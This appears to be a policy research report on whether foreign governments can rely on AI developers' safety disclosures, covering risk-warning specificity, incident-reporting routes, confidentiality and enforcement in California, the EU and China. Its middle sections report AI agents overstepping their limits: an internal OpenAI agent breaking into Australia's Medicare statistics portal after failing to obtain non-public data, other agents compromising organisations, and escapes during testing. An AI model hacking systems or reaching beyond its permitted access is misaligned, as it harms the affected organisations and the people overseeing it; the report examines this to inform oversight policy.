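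Share prices moved more when companies filed more specific warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity went with an extra price movement of 0.08 percentage points over three days, which is small compared with the average movement of about 4%. The same increase went with a rise of about 2% in trading volume. To check whether some other trait of the companies explained the link, Hope and colleagues compared the specificity scores from 2006 with price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the mandate, and found no link.

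A smaller test is closer to the work of foreign officials, who judge how badly things could go. Analysts at Morgan Stanley have to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast for each share. A wide gap should mean that the share is hard to predict. In 627 cases, the gap was a reliable guide to this only for companies whose warnings were among the most specific fifth.

Hope and colleagues also found that companies with more trade secrets to protect wrote less specific warnings. They measured the need for secrecy partly by research spending, and few companies spend more on research than frontier AI developers. If the pattern carries over, AI disclosures would be unusually vague even if developers did not fear fines.

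### Have the new laws made AI frameworks vaguer?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the specificity of AI safety frameworks before and after the American and European laws took effect. The nearest evidence is indirect. The Future of Life Institute found that fuller frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. This resembles a trend that Hope and colleagues found in annual reports, where risk warnings gained specific details over time but their word count grew faster.

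*Silent Revision* collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. It concludes that outsiders have trouble following the revisions and that the gaps in the record are not random. It also criticises the EU and California for accepting only the latest version.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort by running Hope and colleagues' software on every version of each framework and comparing developers that SB 53 covers with those that it doesn't. The result would be hard to interpret, because developers also learned a great deal about testing during these years and competition between them increased. A change in wording might therefore have little to do with the law.

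### Why foreign readers lose more

Domestic officials can respond to a vague sentence by asking what it means. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 American states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their August letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) criticised the company for failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was isolated. Such a phrase can reassure readers who don't ask who checked it.

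A letter doesn't guarantee a useful reply, and California has accused OpenAI of obstructing its subpoenas. But a company risks much more by ignoring a state attorney general than by ignoring an official in Kenya or Brazil. The main exception among foreign authorities is the EU's AI Office, which can demand answers.

Suppose developers all promise "appropriate" protection for model weights in their frameworks, but half mean protection against foreign intelligence services and half mean protection against ordinary criminals. A regulator that can ask will learn which protection each developer means, if the developers answer honestly, but a foreign government that can't ask has a 50% chance of being wrong about each developer.

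A foreign government could assume the weaker meaning of a vague disclosure every time. This would keep it from overestimating a developer's security, but it would also treat careful developers as careless ones, so they would gain nothing abroad from their extra spending on security. For a government that already distrusts the developer's home state, this is probably the natural way to read the disclosure.

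### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Telling companies to be specific doesn't achieve much. The SEC has done so since 2005, and it sometimes complains to a company directly. One reviewer told Eagle Materials, a building products maker, that a warning about its pension fund was "too broad and generic". Risk sections still grew longer without becoming proportionally more specific.

There is better evidence for requiring numbers. Hope and colleagues analyzed numerical details separately from names and found that only the numerical details had a statistically significant link to share prices, with dates and sums of money mattering most. An AI law could require developers to disclose the hours spent on each safety test, the share of dangerous requests that a model refused, or the number of escapes during testing. Developers would still choose how to count. OpenAI's two very different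 totals for lost control of its agents show how much that choice can matter, so the law would also have to define its terms.

Templates are promising but untested. Charnock and colleagues propose a standard table for models that a developer uses internally. The developer would report, for instance, whether the models run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Both questions require specific answers, but others in the table are looser, such as what safeguards are in place. The finding that SEC staff are more lenient about wording that resembles other companies' is a reason for a template to fix the questions and the units but not supply sample answers, which would encourage developers to copy them.

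Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would protect trade secrets, but foreign governments would mostly get the summaries. A common template would help them more if several countries adopted it. In a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that results are comparable and open to review, which suggests some interest in China too.

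The SEC also requires companies with more than 15 pages of risk warnings to add a two-page summary, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?*. A summary saves time, but it can't be more precise than the text it condenses. The association describes an alternative that links each warning to the relevant line in the company's accounts. An AI disclosure could similarly link each safety claim to the test result that supports it, which would at least expose claims with no supporting test.

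Requiring developers to give reasons for redactions has the least evidence behind it. California already does this where secrecy allows, but there seems to be no research on whether developers redact less as a result. The reasons can also be boilerplate, such as "We removed this to protect trade secrets," which would fit almost any deletion. A more specific reason, such as "We removed the results of two tests on nerve agents because they describe a working method," would let a foreign government decide whether to ask its own experts to run similar tests.

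## What reaches foreign governments

A foreign government can read a published safety framework, even a vague one. The incident reports and risk assessments that developers file with regulators are often more specific, but a foreign government usually can't read them unless the regulator shares them, a lawsuit or a parliament makes them public, or someone leaks them.

### Who can pass on a confidential filing

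SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, names state bodies and the federal government as recipients of incident reports, but no foreign government. Before sending a report even to these recipients, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

The same clause covers whistleblower reports but not the quarterly summaries of risk from internal models. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so SB 53 provides no way for even the federal government to get them.

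SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid California from sharing an incident report abroad, but a state official would probably need authority from another law to do so. Federal officials could forward a report that California had sent them, since SB 53 sets no conditions on what they do with it. By that route, the report would reach the Australian or Kenyan government only if state and federal officials had each decided to share it.

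Emergencies may be an exception. SB 53 requires a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but it doesn't require that authority to be American. If an escaped agent had injured patients in a Sydney hospital and was still interfering with the ventilators, the appropriate authority might well be the Australian police.

| Information | Who gets it first | How another government could get it |
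|---|---|---|
| System cards and published frameworks | Everyone | By downloading them |
| Californian incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | From Washington, if California has sent the report there |
| Californian summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 provides no route |
| EU model reports and incident reports | AI Office | From the Commission, under a confidentiality arrangement |
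| Chinese safety assessments | Cyberspace Administration of China | The public entry shows only that the service has completed its filing |
| A developer's warning to an organisation its agents have hacked | The victim | From the victim |

The last route is now used often. By early October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A government may not know that a company or hospital in its country has been notified. Anthropic's agents had compromised at least three organisations, and by late September the company had not publicly named them.

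### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

One of these warnings went to the Australian government, and the emails and text messages that followed are now public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and there was no evidence it had reached patients' records.

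Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the breach at the time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began reviewing old training and test runs. It found the breach during that review and had recorded it internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

The agency's security team read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent its email. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

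Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September at the United Nations in New York. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had complained to Sam Altman that day about both the delay and the way OpenAI had sent its warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the company hadn't notified Australia for three months because it hadn't known about the breach. That explains the delay until August but not the next four weeks.

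OpenAI explained those four weeks when it apologised on 29 September. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had wanted to investigate first so it could give Australia a full account. It admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was better to warn people even with partial information.

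OpenAI had also decided for itself which incidents to report. Its agents had accessed sites belonging to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. OpenAI judged that a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, didn't meet its own criterion for disclosure because the agent's actions "seemed consistent with public access". According to Information Age's reconstruction, the agent had tried to get non-public data there. An Australian official might reasonably want to hear about failed attempts too.

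Still, Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI volunteered the information. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered it otherwise. Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, this intrusion had gone unnoticed by anyone else when OpenAI reported it. It did so privately, at a time when regulators and journalists were already looking closely at its agents, so the case doesn't show what a developer would do under less scrutiny.

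### Which law required a warning

Apparently none did. Like the Hugging Face break-in, the breach seems to fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Even if it had counted, OpenAI would have reported to California, not to Australia. Under the EU's incident rules, OpenAI would at most have reported to Brussels.

Australian law didn't require the company whose software broke in to report the hack. The country's data-breach rules put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information, and investigators had found no sign that the agent had accessed any. Officials are considering whether the hack broke Australian law, but a ban on hacking doesn't oblige those responsible to report it.

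The dates show how much a reporting deadline would have helped:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

If SB 53 had covered the breach and had required OpenAI to tell the affected country, its 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour limit, which takes effect in January, would have expired on 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, well over half of the total. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a deadline. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

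Australia could also remove most of its own nine days by giving developers a contact who is on duty at all hours, which would be far easier than passing a law.

### Australia's response

An Australian parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its early advice in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. This would give the government some leverage, but only over companies that want to train models there.

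On 10 November, Albanese released 18 recommendations from a separate government review and accepted all of them. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. Another was to examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

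The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator the same day. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would have to assess risks, report incidents, let third parties evaluate their models and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

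None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, and the government plans legislation for 2027. If it passes, Australia will get some reports directly from foreign developers, as the EU already does, instead of relying on California or a company's goodwill.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. This is weak evidence that either company is careful. OpenAI had just apologised for reporting too late and had little to gain by opposing a deadline, and Anthropic said it had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none.

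Australia has also withheld information. It published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so other governments can't use the findings to check their own websites for similar weaknesses. The emails and text messages became public in late November only after a senator asked for them.

### Channels between governments

Governments can also learn about models from each other. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Australia, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States were among the founders, but China was not. The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download. The exercise helped the institutes compare their methods, but it didn't require confidential information from any company.

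That year, the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published reports on both, so officials elsewhere could read the main results. Any sensitive findings presumably stayed with the two institutes and the companies.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes this sort of joint work from coordination, in which governments merely endorse the same aims. Its example of coordination is a statement on AI that 27 countries and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024. Such a statement tells an official almost nothing about whether a particular model is dangerous, though a joint test can provide some evidence.

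Institutes can also make agreements directly with foreign developers. Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to American models this way, but has no legal right to it. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to demand access as one of ten gaps in Britain's defences. The developer's home government can also interfere, as the White House did when it asked for a US review before the British tests.

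The US government's assessment process under Executive Order 14409 is classified. A foreign government can see the results only if Washington decides to share them, most likely with allies that already exchange intelligence with it. Those allies could then know more about an American model than its system card discloses, while other governments would have only the card. Outsiders probably couldn't tell whether Washington had shared any results.

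Rival governments have fewer channels for sharing information about AI safety. The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement required the governments to share companies' test results. The system of incident alerts that US officials proposed to China in September 2026 would come closer to what Australia needed in June.

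An alert would matter more between rivals because they could easily mistake an accident for an attack. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected Australia and OpenAI to resolve the matter because Australia wants the company in the country. But China's government might have assumed that an American agent inside its health system was working for American intelligence.

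A prompt warning would be some evidence that an intrusion was accidental, because spies rarely tell the victim which vulnerability they used. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers report half of their agents' accidental intrusions, while only 5% of deliberate intrusions come with such a warning. A warning would then be ten times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate intrusion. Officials who initially thought an accident and a deliberate intrusion equally likely should become 91% confident that it was an accident, but those who initially gave an accident a 5% chance should reach only about 34%. Even a damaging admission may therefore fail to convince a rival, though it could still make immediate retaliation less likely.

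### The price of openness

Publishing everything would solve the problem of access but create others. On 10 September, for example, the hole in the Medicare portal was still open as far as OpenAI knew, and a detailed public announcement that day would have shown criminals how to get in. Security researchers usually warn the victim privately and publish the details once the hole is fixed.

Details of how a developer guards its model weights stay useful to a thief for much longer, because the developer can't easily rebuild its security after every disclosure.

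In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. A rival has to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that it learns how to attack. If reassuring the rival would require the state to reveal more than it safely can, the two can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

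The same reasoning suggests that some AI disclosures are much easier to share than others. A developer can reveal that its model completed 80% of a set of hacking tasks without explaining how. But to convince a sceptical government that nobody could steal its model's weights, it might have to describe its network, its locks and the staff who can open them, and that description would help a thief. Coe and Vaynman wrote about states and their weapons, though, so applying their argument to companies is an inference.

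Bucknall and colleagues identify similar risks in safety research. Tests of whether a model could help make a biological or nuclear weapon may involve sensitive information about the weapons, and a government that shares its tests could leak that information to a rival. They think research into verification methods and shared protocols is a better area for rivals to cooperate in.

Two of their historical examples suggest how to narrow a disclosure. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with agreed sensors of a set resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Governments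 could agree in advance on how much detail an AI disclosure should contain, for example by including whether a model passed a given test but leaving out the questions and answers.

Confidential filing is the usual compromise, and it seems to make developers more candid. OpenAI gave California's attorney general a far higher incident count than it had given the public, although it was under investigation at the time. Developers might disclose less if they expected California to forward their reports to dozens of governments.

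Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If, hypothetically, each government that received a report had an independent 5% chance of leaking it, sharing it with ten governments would create a 40% chance of at least one leak. This risk may be one reason regulators limit who sees such filings.

A regulator could avoid much of this downside by telling the affected country only which of its systems an agent had entered, when, and how to fix the vulnerability. OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained little more than that, and it was enough for the agency to find the vulnerability. Such notices wouldn't help a government judge whether a developer is careful in general, because the government would learn only about incidents that had already reached its own territory.

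### How governments have treated companies' statements

Services Australia treated OpenAI's email as a tip. Its staff first tested whether the vulnerability was real, with help from specialists in breaking into systems, and began repairs while they investigated. Australian officials also checked for themselves whether the agent had accessed personal information, although OpenAI had said it had found no evidence of this.

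They therefore checked both the admission and the reassurance, which they could do because they had the hacked server. They couldn't have checked a statement about OpenAI's internal monitoring in the same way. The parliamentary committee asked for experts inside AI companies six days after it had heard OpenAI's apology and Anthropic's assurance that it had looked for incidents. This suggests that its members didn't want to rely on such statements.

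British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had similar doubts. They want mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of companies' safety claims. They note that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. The committee, which doesn't speak for the British government, is also gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety and hopes Britain will help secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

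The EU's AI Office went further and sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These bodies mostly complained that companies had told them too little or too late, or that nobody independent had checked the disclosures. None is known to have accused a company of lying in its disclosures.

China's reaction is harder to judge. Xinhua reported OpenAI's apology to the Australian inquiry and its support for mandatory reporting, but a state news agency has its own reasons to publicise American companies' failures.

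## Whether the enforcing state can be trusted

A fine for lying reassures foreign officials only if they think the company expects it to be enforced. That depends on whether the company's home state would punish a lie even when the truth would embarrass its leading industry or its armed forces.

In the earlier invented example, 95% of careful developers publish a reassurance about their testing, as do 30% of careless ones if they fear punishment and 95% if they don't. An official who is initially 50% confident that a developer is careful should become 72% confident after reading the reassurance if they think the home state is 90% likely to enforce its law, but only 52% confident if they think it is 10% likely.

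### What a foreign official could check

Outsiders can't observe a state's willingness to punish its own companies, but they can look for conditions that make punishment more likely.

| Condition | What a foreign official could check |
|---|---|
| The regulator is free of political direction | Who can dismiss its head or stop a case |
| Courts can overrule the government | Whether the government has lost cases it cared about, and then complied |
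| Enforcement is visible abroad | Whether complaints, evidence and judgments are public |
| Nobody can suspend the rules quietly | Whether a suspension needs a vote or a published order |
| The state has no interest in the falsehood | Whether the truth would hurt its army, spies or leading companies |

The condition about courts helps foreign readers less than it seems to, because they worry about lax enforcement and courts mostly restrain excessive punishment. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law. A reluctant regulator can therefore leave a law unenforced unless someone else can sue.

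### Why limits on a government make it easier to believe

Douglass North and Barry Weingast explained in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) how a ruler can gain by giving up power. England's Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late or not at all. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled the crown's finances, and kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate it paid eventually fell. North and Weingast concluded that people lent more because the king could no longer easily cheat them.

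Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh objected in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the Glorious Revolution. If they are right, outsiders need a long record before they trust new institutions, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The British case also differs from California's because many of the people the king might have cheated had seats or friends in Parliament, while a foreign institution such as a hospital in Sydney has no vote in California.

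The political scientist Kenneth Schultz identified a second source of credibility in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998). In his model, a government threatens another country, and an opposition party that hopes to win the next election knows whether the threat is a bluff. The opposition gains by exposing a bluff but suffers if it opposes a threat that works. Its support therefore makes the threat more believable, and the government bluffs less often because it expects to be exposed. By analogy, a foreign official should give more weight to a government's assurance about an AI company if a rival party could check it and chose not to object.

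Autocracies can bind themselves too, although both theories seem to favour democracies. Jessica Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), found that most kinds of autocracy made threats about as credible as those of democracies. Credibility depended on whether powerful insiders could punish the leader and whether foreigners could see this. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser went further in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), finding no democratic advantage when they counted only genuine coercive threats.

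Schultz's mechanism also fails when the opposition doesn't know the truth. Democracies classify military programmes, and the US government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and losing that evidence sometimes ends the case. If spies stole a model's weights from a defence contractor, the opposition might never hear about it.

The three main enforcers differ in who appoints them and who can overrule them:

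| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration (CAC) |
| Who chooses its leaders | Voters | National governments, with the European Parliament's consent | The Communist Party's leadership |
| Who can decide to drop a case | The attorney general | The commissioners | The CAC or the Party's leadership |
| Who can overturn a penalty | State courts, and the US Supreme Court on federal questions | The EU's courts | Chinese courts, which the Party also leads |

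### State prosecutors under federal pressure

California, New York and Illinois elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, so neither a governor nor the president can dismiss them. California's suit against OpenAI is good evidence that an independently elected attorney general will take legal action against a leading local company.

Independence from politicians doesn't guarantee independence from industry. One contributor to Ziosi and colleagues' guide to implementing SB 53 has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a field with few experts, but a suspicious foreign reader will notice them.

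The greater threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and then dropped it, according to CSIS. That December, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to its staff, followed on 9 January. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law Trump had named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

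Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules.

For a foreign reader, the most worrying part of the order concerns grants. Trump told federal agencies to work out whether they could make some grants conditional on a state's binding agreement not to enforce its AI laws during the grant period. If California accepted such a condition for SB 53, the statute would remain on the books and developers would probably still publish their frameworks, but the state would not fine them for violations during that period. An official in Nairobi who looked up the law could not tell from its text that California had stopped enforcing it. There is no public sign that California has agreed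 to such a condition.

Congress can't override state law as quietly, because it has to vote. Several drafts appeared in 2026:

- Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws on developing models but leave laws on using them.
- DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording of that bill's draft could override three states' laws on frontier developers. The draft would also give the federal AI testing centre a director appointed by the commerce secretary.
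- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September draft that would override state AI laws while giving the federal government a power to block models that no state has.

Congress had passed none of them by early December. Even a federal law stricter than SB 53 could reassure foreign governments less, because it would probably move enforcement from elected state prosecutors to officials who serve the president.

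The White House's March 2026 framework would stop US states from regulating AI development, partly because of the implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A foreign government has an interest in states keeping that power, because a prosecutor who plays no part in foreign policy has less reason to hide an embarrassing truth from foreigners.

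The same framework would let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws. California based its suit against OpenAI on general laws, so similar suits might survive even if SB 53 didn't.

Federal law is no safer from suspension. In February 2025 Trump paused new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans companies from bribing foreign officials, because he thought the law put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed them in June under narrower guidelines. Because Trump published the order, foreign governments at least knew about the pause, but they also learned that a president can set aside a law on American companies' conduct abroad to help them compete.

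### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also make disclosures less reliable by punishing a company for its candour, which is roughly what Anthropic accused the Trump administration of doing in 2026.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The contract allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic publicly refused to drop the two prohibitions, arguing among other things that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

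On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. No American company had received that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It told an appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. SB 53's fines are far smaller. Other developers that sell to the Pentagon may reasonably decide not to disclose their models' weaknesses in military use. SB 53 wouldn't stop them, because it excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

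The government had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check" for punishing critics. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions at issue. The government had also largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could tamper with its models through a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

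A week later the Pentagon's Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation rested on the other law, which Lin's ruling didn't cover, so the announcement wasn't the defiance it appeared to be.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't count a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Lin's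 ruling on the parallel designation stayed in effect.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

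A federal judge ruled against the president and the defence secretary on national security within six months, but the company stayed on a Pentagon blacklist. Judicial review has some support even among the administration's allies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, disagrees with Lin on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, but accepts that the government can't end judicial review just by citing national security.

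The dispute also produced something like the informative opposition in Schultz's model. Retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, whose companies stood to gain if Anthropic lost its contracts.

Foreign officials learned more about American military AI from this litigation than from any system card. They can now read which uses the Pentagon's contract allowed, and that Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or technically enforce its own restrictions. Even an honest developer may therefore be unable to tell another government what the US military does with its model.

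### The Commission's mixed roles

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but the Commission also proposes laws and negotiates trade deals. EU law sets a stricter standard for national data protection authorities than for the AI Office, requiring them to be completely independent.

Trade politics have already affected the timing of a penalty. In September 2025 the European Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, reportedly because he feared it would endanger a trade deal with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened to retaliate. In December the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the country over his role in regulating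 online platforms. The Commission withstood the pressure over Google, but outsiders cannot know how many cases it has decided not to open.

The European Commission may also be under pressure to protect European developers. In November 2023, while Mistral was lobbying for lighter treatment, France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation instead of binding rules for the models underlying AI products. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, but an American official reading Mistral's safety report could fairly ask whether the Commission would punish Mistral as readily as OpenAI. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so the official has no past fines to compare.

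The EU's courts protect companies by reviewing the Commission's fines. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act, and in 2022 the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion antitrust fine against Intel. A fine that survives this review should be more persuasive to foreign governments than the Commission's initial decision.

American officials have been hostile to European enforcement. In the title of a February 2025 memorandum, the White House promised to defend American companies from "overseas extortion" and unfair fines. A third country such as Brazil might trust European enforcement more because of this hostility, since a regulator that Washington accuses of excessive harshness is unlikely to cover up for OpenAI. American officials who believe the memorandum would consider a European fine weaker evidence, because they would suspect the Commission of wanting the money.

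### Chinese enforcement and the power to silence

China can punish a leading company. In the summer of 2021, the CAC began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares started trading in New York, and two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for violating data laws. A Chinese developer that considers lying to the CAC has good reason to fear punishment.

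The Chinese authorities can also punish a company for reporting a danger to foreigners before telling the government. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to it. Chinese rules allow companies to report an undisclosed flaw to the product's maker but not to other foreigners. If a Chinese developer's AI agents broke into a foreign hospital, the developer would probably consult Beijing before warning anyone, though no such case is publicly known.

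Chinese courts are a weak check on any of this, and the government doesn't claim otherwise. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's top judge, told court officials to resist "erroneous" Western ideas, including judicial independence.

In *Assuring Intelligence*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that Chinese state certification isn't credible in Europe and allied markets because procurement officers there can't justify purchases based on certificates that their own stakeholders don't recognise. Nguyen doesn't cite a survey of those officers and urges Washington to build a competing system, so this is informed opinion rather than a measurement of foreign belief.

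China's government could reasonably reply that a promise by the Party's leadership doesn't expire at an election, while Biden's order on AI reporting lasted only until the next president took office. If Chinese leaders publicly staked their reputation on accurate incident reports, they could make companies comply faster than any American court could. But Weeks's argument requires insiders who can punish a leader for breaking such a promise, and since China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, outsiders have had more reason to doubt that insiders can. The promise would also be least reliable when the truth embarrassed the Party or the army.

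### Different proof for allies and rivals

Allies check whether each other's institutions are independent. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. The US government had appointed an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance, but the judges found that the ombudsperson wasn't independent enough of the executive and couldn't bind the intelligence agencies. The US government then created a special review court. In 2025 the EU's General Court found the review court independent enough, and the claimant appealed. An ally's doubts about AI enforcement could probably be just as specific, and a home state could answer them by changing its institutions.

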